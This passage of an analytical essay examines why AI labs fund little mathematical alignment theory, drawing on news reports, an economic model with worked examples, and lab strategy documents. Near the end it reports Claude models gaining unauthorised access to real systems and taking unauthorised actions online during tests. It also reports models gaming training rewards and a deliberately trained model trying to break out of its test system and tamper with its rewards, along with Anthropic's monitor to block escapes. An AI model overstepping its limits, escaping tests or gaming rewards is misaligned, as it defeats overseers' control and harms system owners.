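University researchers need publications to get jobs, grants and tenure. A lab researcher's salary does not depend directly on whether NeurIPS accepts a paper, and researchers can publish in other ways. Google DeepMind's interpretability team and Leo Gao both set out their research plans in forum posts. Labs report many of their safety tests in system cards, which are documents released with a model. System cards also have deadlines, but these depend on the product launch rather than a conference.

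Labs also hold some papers back. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. Three former researchers told the newspaper that the group was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher on the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now".

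These restrictions on publishing weaken the argument from publication cycles, because researchers who may not be allowed to publish have less reason to choose topics that suit a conference. The restrictions should also do little harm to theory. A theorem about debate gives a competitor almost nothing to build into a product, and a six-month delay is short compared with a project that takes years. A DeepMind researcher who wanted to publish might even choose theory because it is easier to publish, although there is no sign that many have done so.

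Publications still matter to lab staff in other ways. Future employers can read their papers but not their internal memos, and some scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports data from Zeki, a firm that tracks where researchers work. DeepMind's staff losses grew at around the time it introduced stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers say the rules may have weakened one of its main attractions for research-minded staff. But of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If they had left mainly for the freedom to publish, more of them would probably have gone to universities. Pay, or the chance to work on a stronger model, could explain these moves at least as well.

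Conferences may influence labs' research more through hiring than through pressure to publish. If labs recruit people with long lists of conference papers, most of their staff will be good at getting a result in six months, and may keep choosing six-month projects even when nobody requires it. Labs would then have few theorists even if they didn't press anyone to publish. This explanation is plausible, but labs don't disclose how they weigh applicants' publications. It would also be hard to distinguish from Irving's learned-experience explanation, since the same recruits would have spent their careers watching experiments succeed.

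### A journal for alignment theory

In 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that will focus at first on foundational research, including theories of agents, formal safety proofs, learning theory and scalable oversight. They want papers that deserve more rigorous review than a blog post gets but don't suit a machine-learning conference, for example because they don't improve a score on a well-known benchmark. They say people commonly report a shortage of venues for such work, though the announcement includes no figures for how often conferences reject it.

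Riedel and MacKinlay also criticize the alternatives. Traditional journals are slow and often don't know the alignment literature. Workshops filter poorly and don't provide the formal publications that help a career. Online forums are fast, but expert reviewers rarely examine any but the most popular posts.

The Alignment Journal's policy is close to the reverse of Google DeepMind's proxy-task rule. The journal asks for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem, an impossibility proof or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" would qualify. The journal also welcomes experiments that test such a claim, and failed attempts at formalisation if the authors can explain the failure. Editors will normally reject benchmark papers without review, along with interpretability papers that only describe what the researchers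 found in a model.

People who lead mathematical agendas will help run the journal. Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, are senior editors, and Christiano and Irving are advisers. The boards also include lab staff, among them Benjamin Van Roy of Google DeepMind and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist on OpenAI's safety team. Authors will therefore have reviewers who understand the subject, but outsiders may wonder whether a board so committed to these agendas will judge work on them strictly.

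The Alignment Journal intends to pay its reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent report, and another $100 for each week the report arrived before a four-week deadline. One reviewer of each accepted paper would also earn $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract", one to three public paragraphs on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. Riedel and MacKinlay tried a cheaper version at a 2025 conference, for about $850 a paper. The first reports came promptly but follow-up replies were slower, and they could not tell how much of the promptness was due to the conference's deadlines.

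The reviewer abstract, a signed page from an expert, is most relevant to the legibility filter. Riedel and MacKinlay want funders and researchers in neighbouring fields to be able to see which results are good, and the abstract could give a lab manager a reason to keep a theorist whose work the manager can't follow. But it would come only at the end of a project, so it wouldn't help someone with two years of unfinished proofs.

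They planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it is too early to say how much good work was waiting for a venue. If many strong theory papers arrive, some of them from labs, the lack of a suitable venue probably did hold the subject back. If few arrive, that would suggest the shortage begins earlier, when people choose what to work on. The journal's standards may also exclude some ideas whose value takes years to show. Each paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now, and the chance that it will be useful to someone eventually is not enough. Some of the moderately novel papers in Wang and colleagues' study, which took nine years to pull ahead, might have failed that test.

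## Compute-centred projects and the division of labour

A frontier lab has huge numbers of AI chips and unreleased models, which universities mostly lack, so its planners naturally favour projects that need them. Hardly anyone else can study how an unreleased model reacts to a new kind of training, while anyone with the right education could write a proof about debate. If planners rank projects this way, they may choose the experiment over the proof every time, even if they think well of the proof.

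This is an argument from comparative advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab team could finish six experiments or three proofs in a year, and a university team one experiment or two proofs. The lab team is better at both, but it gives up two experiments for each proof, while the university team gives up only half an experiment, so it makes sense for the university to supply the proofs. This works only if someone pays the university team, because otherwise the lab sensibly specialises in experiments and nobody writes the proofs.

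Labs also cite their access to frontier models to justify their existence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the world is better off if his company stays at the frontier, partly because it can then do empirical safety research. Research that doesn't need a frontier model does not support that argument.

A shortage of chips cannot by itself keep mathematics out, though, because mathematics needs so few of them. A theorist needs a post, a salary and some of a manager's attention, but uses almost none of the chips that an extra experimenter would have to share with everyone already at the lab. A shortage should therefore make theorists more attractive to hire relative to experimenters.

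### What a shortage of compute explains

The best-documented shortage followed OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years and committed 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. The intermediate steps were experimental, such as using AI to help judge other AI systems, or deliberately training misaligned models to see whether tests detected them. OpenAI called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and advertised for machine-learning researchers and engineers.

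OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both its leaders resigned. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" capacity, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

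According to one source, nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. OpenAI had promised the compute for work on the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might have counted. These ambiguities slightly help OpenAI's case, but they also show how hard it is to hold a company to such a promise.

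Kahn's sources said Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the team's leaders, was the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. He stopped working at the company after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse from then on, though one said the team had struggled from the start.

So a lab can give too little compute to safety research that it has publicly called vital, and access to compute can depend on one person's standing. But OpenAI had recruited this team for experimental research, and a shortage of chips gives a team some reason to turn to pen-and-paper work. After the team closed, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety required "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development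 and less effort on theoretical approaches to future ones. That preference fits the learned-experience explanation, or a legibility filter, and a lab could hold it however many chips it had.

Chips were still scarce in 2026. Established labs often complain that they lack the capacity to train new models, serve customers and do blue-sky research all at once, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, draws on ten current and former employees. It describes how OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said researchers who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. One former senior employee felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

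Jerry Tworek's case is the most relevant to mathematics, because he reportedly asked for staff as well as compute. Tworek had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting the old. People close to him said the company's leaders refused both requests, and he left in January 2026. However, people familiar with the dispute said that Jakub Pachocki, by then the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. The refusal was therefore at least partly a judgement about the quality of his approach.

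The teams that made OpenAI's image and video generators also felt neglected, though their work was neither slow nor theoretical, so OpenAI seems to have favoured its main line of research over everything else. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, rejected the employees' account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute. Both sides could be right if most of that research concerns language models. A mathematical agenda would be far from that main line, so it would probably have trouble getting posts approved even though it needed few computing credits.

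### OpenAI's case for outside research

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK's AI Security Institute set up. In the announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that labs are uniquely placed to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of compute, but concedes that in many kinds of useful inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It says independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap".

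The first concession comes close to stating the division-of-labour explanation outright. But OpenAI was describing its own choices in public, and saying that it leaves work to others because they do it equally well sounds better than saying that it could not make room for the work. Still, OpenAI also funded the outside researchers, which the argument did not strictly require.

The remark about roadmaps gives the structural explanation some support. If a theoretical idea can deserve funding without fitting a roadmap, a lab that plans by roadmap will turn away some good ideas. But OpenAI doesn't say why the ideas fit badly. It doesn't mention promotions, publication or product deadlines, and its phrase "any one organization" covers universities and nonprofits as well.

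OpenAI also wants research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". Someone who thought the mathematical agendas worthless would be unlikely to write that, so it counts against the harshest version of the quality explanation. A milder version remains plausible, since one can think that each idea will probably fail and still want a few as insurance. The learned-experience explanation also remains plausible, because OpenAI says in the same announcement that deploying models step by step gives it "concrete evidence about what works in practice", and it keeps its own effort close to model building.

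The size of the grant is weak evidence of how strongly OpenAI believes in the ideas. In the same month OpenAI raised $110 billion, according to Transformer, about 14,700 times the size of the grant. At a salary of $300,000, the grant would pay 25 researchers for a year, roughly the number on the Superalignment team when OpenAI closed it. The money matters much more to the recipients. It makes up about a fifth of a fund worth over £27 million, which was to support 60 projects in its first round, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

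OpenAI did not pick the projects either. It says its money does not influence the selection and lets the fund support more proposals that experts have already reviewed. The company got a good deal of favourable publicity, since Britain's deputy prime minister helped to announce the grant at an international summit. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026) that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". She may well believe this, but the grant does not show it, because someone who gave the average project a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering could have approved the same grant. A few permanent posts for theorists inside the company would be better evidence, because they would use the headcount and attention that Tworek could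 not get.

### Scientists who accept less pay for freedom

An economic model gives the division of labour a firmer basis. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) asked when a line of research should move from universities to firms. They show that early research can belong outside firms even when a firm could own every idea completely. The traditional case for public research, by contrast, is that firms underinvest in ideas whose benefits they cannot keep to themselves.

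In the model, a line of research has k stages and yields a product worth V only if every stage succeeds. In the simplest version, one scientist works on each stage. Once she has studied the previous result, she can follow a practical strategy, which completes the stage with probability p, or an alternative one, which she may find more interesting but never completes it. With probability α she prefers the practical strategy. Having to follow the strategy she likes less is as bad for her as losing z in money. She could earn R in another occupation.

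A university pays a scientist R and lets her choose the strategy, so the stage succeeds with probability αp. A firm always orders the practical strategy, so the stage succeeds with probability p. But the firm has to pay her R + (1 − α)z, because she knows she may dislike that strategy. Neither employer can avoid this by hiring someone with the right tastes, because nobody knows which strategy a scientist will prefer until she has seen the idea.

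Write Π(i + 1) for the value of having completed stage i, which is V after the last stage. The expected payoff from stage i is then

firm: pΠ(i + 1) − R − (1 − α)z

university: αpΠ(i + 1) − R.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − α)(pΠ(i + 1) − z). The firm is therefore the better place exactly when

pΠ(i + 1) > z,

which is the condition that Aghion and colleagues derive. (Where they later write it out in full, they appear to deduct one wage too many, since for the last stage the longer version contradicts their own result, pV > z.) A line becomes more valuable with each success, because less can still go wrong. Once the firm is the better place it stays so, and the research should move from university to firm at most once. This holds even if some stages are much harder than others.

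That comparison does not establish that the early stages are worth doing at all. A university stage is worth its cost only if αpΠ(i + 1) exceeds R. Early stages therefore belong outside firms when

R/α < pΠ(i + 1) < z.

Below this range the stage isn't worth funding anywhere, and above it a firm should take over. The range is empty unless αz > R, which is also the paper's condition under which a university can start a line one stage earlier than a firm could.

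If firms pay a fraction g more than universities, this condition is equivalent to α > 1/(1 + g). Aghion and colleagues cite Stern's (2004) study of job offers to new biology PhDs, which found that scientists gave up roughly 20–30% of their salary for more freedom. With a gap of 25%, free scientists would have to choose the practical strategy more than 80% of the time for the condition to hold. Aghion and colleagues think figures like Stern's understate the true gap, because they leave out scientists who would never consider working for a firm, and because firms also have to pay supervisors.

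The pay gap in AI is wider. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an issue of Transformer's weekly newsletter, reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as American professors of philosophy, political science and economics, whose median salaries run from $80,000 to $124,000. If firms pay three times the university salary, free researchers need to choose the practical strategy only a third of the time. But labs probably pay so much mainly to compete for scarce staff, and only a little to make up for lost freedom. The newsletter adds that access to the models may attract people even more than the money. That would weaken Aghion and colleagues' explanation for the gap, though a theorist on a lab's pay scale would still cost nearly three times as much as one outside.

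### A four-stage agenda

Suppose a mathematical agenda has to produce a definition, a theorem about idealised systems, a theorem about realistic ones, and then a training method that works. The figures in this example are invented. Each stage takes one researcher three years and has a 50% chance of success if she follows the practical strategy. Left to choose freely, she would follow that strategy 75% of the time. Employing her costs $0.3 million per stage outside a lab and $0.9 million inside one, so z is $2.4 million. The finished method is worth $20 million.

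The expected payoffs below, in millions of dollars, are calculated backwards from the last stage, assuming the better choice at every later stage.

| Stage | pΠ(i + 1) | Payoff outside | Payoff in a lab | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Working method | 10.00 | 7.20 | 9.10 | Lab |
| 3. Realistic theorem | 4.55 | 3.11 | 3.65 | Lab |
| 2. Idealised theorem | 1.83 | 1.07 | 0.93 | Outside |
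| 1. Definition | 0.53 | 0.10 | −0.37 | Outside |

If outsiders do the first two stages and a lab does the last two, the agenda is worth about $100,000 on average. It would lose an average of about $440,000 if a lab did all four stages, and about $75,000 if outsiders did. The agenda is worth starting only if outsiders begin it and a lab later takes over, and it is worth most if the lab takes over halfway. With a halfway handover, it produces a working method 3.5% of the time. If a lab did all four stages, that would rise to about 6%, but the work would cost too much.

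Aghion and colleagues also let the employer decide how many scientists to hire. If each has an independent chance p of success, the probability that at least one of n scientists succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A firm that takes over too early hires too few scientists because each costs so much. In one example, a line of research with eight stages succeeds 7.8% of the time if it stays in universities for three stages, but 4.4% of the time if a firm buys it after the first.

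In another version, the alternative strategy can start new lines of research. If it does so with probability q, and the new lines are together worth L, the firm should take over only when pΠ(i + 1) > z + qL. A firm that already owns the idea will ignore the new lines, because they are too far from being profitable at the salaries it pays. Something similar may have happened with debate, where Beth Barnes's experiments at OpenAI exposed a theoretical problem and the labs have mostly continued with experiments.

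Some firms do give researchers freedom. The paper's examples are Google and 3M, which let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. To allow for this, Aghion and colleagues suppose that a manager can direct a scientist only after making an effort to understand the project. The manager succeeds with probability (1 − α)pΠ(i + 1)/θ, where θ measures how hard the project is to understand. Firms then leave scientists fairly free at first and take control as the payoff approaches. They still interfere too much early on because, unlike universities, they can't commit in advance not to.

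On this version, managers who could not understand a mathematician's work would leave her alone, whereas the legibility filter implies that they would end her project. The results differ because the managers in the model already know V and p, and lack only the knowledge they need to give orders. A lab's managers, however, might not know whether a definition of agency was worth $20 million or nothing.

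### Whether anyone picks up the result, and in time

The example stops working if V is large. If the finished method were worth $40 million, a lab could do all four stages at a profit, although the first stage would still be slightly better done outside. A method that reliably aligned superintelligence would presumably be worth billions, so the model seems to imply that labs should hire theorists at once. One way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that the agendas are very unlikely to succeed, which brings back the quality explanation. Another is to assume that a lab could capture little of the benefit, because a published theorem helps its competitors just as much. This is the traditional argument about public research, which Aghion and colleagues' model did not need.

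The model also depends on someone taking up the early result. In Aghion and colleagues' version, an entrepreneur knows what the idea is worth and buys it. Alignment theorists usually publish their work for free, and a lab has to notice it, understand it and assign people to it. If outsiders can't complete the last two stages of the example because these require unreleased AI models, the definition is worth funding only if a lab would take up the idealised theorem at least 80% of the time. The labs' record so far doesn't justify that much confidence.

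A lab could raise those odds by employing a few theorists to read outside work and judge what is ready to use. Under the model, it has a reason to do so, because the third stage of the example is still mathematics and belongs inside the lab. The division of labour therefore justifies a lab in doing little early theory, but not in having almost nobody who can follow it. If the labs are as short of theorists as Irving says, the division of labour cannot explain all of the shortage.

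Aghion and colleagues put no time limit on the research either. The four stages in the example would take 12 years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. That is about halfway through the first stage of an agenda that began in late 2026. David Robinson, who until recently helped to lead safety work at OpenAI, says in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". Companies miss targets, and a theorem that covers a whole class of learners does not become obsolete when a new generation of models arrives. But a proof that arrives after labs have built superintelligence may be too late to use.

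If each three-year stage carried even a 5% chance that events would make the work irrelevant, the $20 million agenda would no longer be worth starting. The $40 million agenda would still be worth starting at a risk of up to a little over 20% per stage. Many people at the labs would put the risk higher than that. They would then have a reason, unrelated to how the labs reward work, to avoid slow mathematics. The same reason would apply equally to the independent researchers whom OpenAI is helping to fund.

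## Product deadlines and urgent safety work

Deadlines and urgent work can leave researchers at a lab no time for slow work, even if superintelligence is still far off. If a company plans to release a model next month, its managers want people working on that model. This pressure is partly commercial, because customers can move to a competitor's newer model, and partly about safety, because every new model has faults that somebody has to find and fix. The structural explanation is mostly about the commercial pressure. But a nonprofit without that pressure could still spend all its time on the latest faults, so it matters which of the two crowds out more mathematics.

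### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained about the compute shortage that sources described to Fortune (2024).

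*OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints Leike's posts in full. Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. The subjects he lists as neglected include security, monitoring, societal impact and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), as well as superalignment. He doesn't mention mathematics, and the achievements he credits to his team were mostly experimental. His account is good evidence that safety research lost out to products at OpenAI, but not that theory lost more than experiments did.

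Altman first replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Brockman then posted a longer answer, which Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) covered. They wrote that they did not yet know when their models would reach the company's safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They also promised to keep doing safety research on different timescales and named scalable oversight as one of the hard problems ahead. They did not respond to the complaint about compute.

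They also did not say why they had closed the team. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted by thezvi, asked whether Altman no longer thought AI was dangerous, or thought the team had the wrong approach or was badly managed. If Altman thought the approach was wrong, that would be a version of the quality explanation, but here it would count against experiments.

According to thezvi, who draws on an interview with Leike, most of OpenAI's safety work outside the team had an easy business case. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests also improves a product, but studying superintelligence usually does not, whether by proof or by experiment. If thezvi is right, commercial pressure affected which safety research survived, as well as how much.

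Few other former employees spoke as openly, but their silence is weak evidence of what they thought. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Altman promised to fix this after her report. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which also sells AI products, so he evidently did not think commercial pressure ruled out the work everywhere.

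### Cancer trials and the wait before a sale

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), the economists Budish, Roin and Williams used clinical trials of cancer treatments to study whether companies neglect research that takes a long time to pay off. A company usually has to show that its drug prolongs life before selling it. A trial can show this quickly if most patients would otherwise die within a year, but it takes much longer if most would live for another ten.

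Nobody can observe how long a trial that no company ran would have taken, so Budish and colleagues used patients' survival as a stand-in for trial length. For each type and stage of cancer, they compared the five-year survival rate with the number of trials, and found fewer trials where patients lived longer.

Two further comparisons suggest that the wait for results is a more likely cause of this tilt than good existing treatments for early cancers or lower demand for new ones. The tilt towards short waits was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones. For blood cancers, regulators have often accepted a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival. In those cancers, how long patients survived made much less difference to the amount of research.

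Budish and colleagues suggest that companies avoid long waits because their managers or investors may be too impatient and because patents expire. A patent typically lasts 20 years from filing, which usually happens before the trials. Suppose one drug needs three years of trials and another needs 12, and each would earn the same profit in every year of protected sales. The first has 17 such years and the second has eight, so even a perfectly patient company would earn less than half as much from the second. If the company also discounts future profits by 10% a year, the second is worth about 28% as much as the first.

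A lab's lead over its competitors is a little like a patent in that it runs out, though much faster. But unlike a cancer trial, which ends with an answer that nearly everyone accepts, a mathematical agenda may produce a theorem whose relevance is still disputed. A successful drug also earns money for the company that tested it, while a published theorem about debate earns a lab almost nothing however quickly someone proves it, so impatience may not be the main reason labs don't pay for one. Independent researchers have also produced little agent foundations work, though they have nothing to sell.

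The result on surrogate endpoints suggests looking for an early measurement that predicts whether slow research will succeed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants roughly this from its proxy tasks. Medical researchers can check a surrogate against later deaths, but there is not yet a way to test an alignment proxy against a superintelligent system. The team's trouble with sparse autoencoders shows that a poor surrogate can mislead researchers.

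Competition may also reduce the value of successful theory. Irving told 80,000 Hours that alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He thinks labs might be able to use a method that was two to ten times slower during a temporary pause, but would find that hard in an all-out race. A lab that expected never to use such a method would have less reason to fund the mathematics behind it.

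### Long-term research on capabilities

If product deadlines keep mathematics out of labs, they should also limit slow research on making models more capable. OpenAI is the best-documented test of this. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent benchmarks. A former employee quoted in the Irish Times said companies are trying to have the best model every quarter, and that this race often requires "trying to do what you know best". Another person familiar with OpenAI's research said the company now treats language models as an engineering problem and is still getting large gains that way, but that original blue-sky research had become "quite tough".

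Jerry Tworek left OpenAI the following month, after seven years, because he wanted to pursue research that was difficult to do there, The Irish Times reports. He had disagreed with Pachocki over how models might keep learning, but he has also blamed conditions across the industry. According to The Decoder, he thinks companies have to keep showing strength to hold on to users and justify their spending on chips. He also blames organisation charts that confine each team to its own responsibilities, which makes research across teams hard. He thinks researchers earn so much that they avoid risking their jobs and chase short-term wins.

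Tworek's point about pay complicates the economic model in which firms pay scientists extra to accept less freedom. If he is right, the extra pay makes researchers cautious, so few of them might take up a ten-year problem even at a lab that offered them complete freedom.

Mark Chen replied that OpenAI has hundreds of projects, started by researchers rather than managers, on long-term questions that go beyond any single product. He also said that deploying models speeds up research by giving scientists faster feedback. Neither he nor the former employees gave figures that an outsider could check. But OpenAI's main research includes the long-term goal of building an automated researcher, so the company seems willing to wait for some results if it expects them to lead to much better models.

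So commercial pressure probably crowded out some long-term capabilities research, as the structural explanation predicts, but it did not remove all of it. A mathematical agenda in alignment is worse placed than most of this research. Deadlines count against it because it is slow. Apart from deadlines, it is also far from the labs' main line of research and unlikely to produce anything a customer would pay for.

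Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever cofounded in June 2024, would be a useful comparison with OpenAI because it was well funded and had released no product by July 2025. It had about 50 employees by then, and investors have valued it at $30 billion. The company said at its launch that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. But as of July 2025 it had disclosed almost nothing about its research, so outsiders could not tell whether its staff were doing any mathematics on alignment. The company also said that it planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so it may be in a hurry even without product deadlines.

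### The pull of urgent safety work

Sometimes a product creates the urgent safety problem. Andrea Vallone led model policy research at OpenAI before leaving for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her departure told The Irish Times that she had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. It is reasonable for such a team to put preventing harm to users ahead of studying complexity theory, but a lab with hundreds of millions of users will always have problems like this, and they will usually look more urgent than mathematical research.

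The founders of Resolution think that urgent safety work can draw in even people who come to a lab to do something else. In their June 2026 announcement, they explain why they decided against joining a lab, though it would have given them its security, access to its models and a view of how it trains them. They chose to stay outside partly because they may find that alignment is harder than people hope, and it is easier to say so loudly from there. They also believe that most safety research at labs "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They think someone who joined with a promise of freedom to try other approaches might still find it hard to escape "the draw towards urgent pre-ASI safety work", meaning work on systems short of superintelligence.

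The founders don't say how many bets there were or name a researcher this happened to. Irving has worked at two labs, so he may know of some, but the founders are also making a case for donors to fund a separate organisation. They admit that they worry about the same pull inside Resolution, which has no products to sell. They hope to resist it by making a varied portfolio part of the organisation's culture from the start and by supporting other independent groups. If they are right to worry, removing product deadlines would not be enough to protect slow research.

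Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how much urgent safety work can accumulate. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and an outside evaluator's setup error had left them connected to the internet. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests.

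Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the response. The company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and for several weeks it paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Staff built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, moved dangerous tests into more secure systems and searched records of earlier tests. They also began studying why the models had behaved this way. Anthropic does not say how many researchers did this work.

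The company's clearest evidence about staffing is a security effort it began in early April, before the incidents. The effort took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Researchers also left pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Teams had to meet set criteria before they could return to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

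In this case, urgent safety work displaced product development and capabilities research, which is the reverse of Leike's complaint. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone had to stop doing theory. It may have protected its theorists, but it may equally have had very few to move.

A temporary emergency need not ruin a long project. Suppose a theorist has to spend two months of every year on urgent problems and loses another month getting back into her proof. A proof that needs three years of work would then take her four, but she would still finish it. The damage is much greater if the urgent work never ends.

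At Anthropic, urgent safety work shows little sign of ending. In February the company undid three days of training on one model after the model began to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. By the spring, developers were creating training environments, the tasks and settings in which models practise, faster than staff could check them. Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that such cheating gets harder to monitor and prevent as models advance.

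Researchers also learn something general from some of this urgent work. Anthropic's staff deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test system and attack other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. This result is evidence about a cause of misalignment and may help with future models, but it came from an experiment on a current model, prompted by faults in current training. A lab that chose all its research this way would do a lot of valuable work without needing theorists.

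### Google DeepMind's preference for quick mitigations

Google DeepMind made speed an explicit part of its strategy in April 2025. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that some approaches could provide stronger and more general theoretical guarantees, but that it is unclear whether these approaches will be ready in time. They prefer an "anytime" approach, which the company could put into practice quickly if necessary, so they concentrate on mitigations that fit easily into the way developers already train models.

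The main reason is that they think developers could plausibly build very powerful AI by 2030. If the chance of such AI arriving is h in each year, given that it has not arrived already, a project that takes n years has a probability of (1 − h)^n of being ready in time. If h is 15%, which makes arrival within five years slightly more likely than not, a one-year project has an 85% chance of being ready and a ten-year project has about a 20% chance. The longer project is better only if it would be more than four times as valuable. If h is 5%, it needs to be only about 1.6 times as valuable.

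These percentages are invented, but the reasoning also applies to researchers outside labs, as with the four-stage agenda. Nor is it an argument against the quality of the theory. Shah and colleagues still consider longer bets such as agent foundations and formal methods worth some investment.

The calculation assumes that quick and slow methods address the same problem, and its result would change if only theory could help with superintelligence. The strategy, however, covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work. Experiments on slightly weaker models may well be informative about the systems it covers.

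Shah and colleagues justify this scope by assuming what they call continuity, meaning that AI will improve without large jumps as developers put in more computing power and research. If so, researchers can test their methods on each generation and catch mistaken assumptions as they appear, and the methods need to work only for the next few steps. Irving doubts that this approach will carry over to superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects a shift once models pass human ability, because all of today's data comes from below that level. He compares the problem to training a Go program against a weak opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one.

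Continuity, as Shah and colleagues define it, also doesn't guarantee much time. They think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and speed up their own development, so that several generations of progress could take very little calendar time. The problems that the strategy defers would then come up when researchers had the least time for slow mathematics. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there might be little time to react, and suggest that AI systems may have to do more of the safety work themselves.

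## What earlier industrial laboratories did with slow research

Long before AI, several companies with deadlines and competitors paid scientists and mathematicians for years of work with no foreseeable product. If the structural explanation means that no profit-seeking firm can do this, a few such cases refute it. They also show what kind of firm did it, how long it kept funding the work, and what the researchers offered in the meantime.

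### Scientists' values and the firm's

Around 1960, American sociologists studied what happened when companies hired scientists in large numbers. Robert Merton had argued that science has its own ethos, in which researchers share their results and answer to other scientists. In *The Scientist in American Industry* (1960), Simon Marcson wrote that people trained that way were difficult to manage because executives expected obedience based on their position, while scientists preferred to follow colleagues who knew the subject. He thought managers did better when they relied on this "colleague authority".

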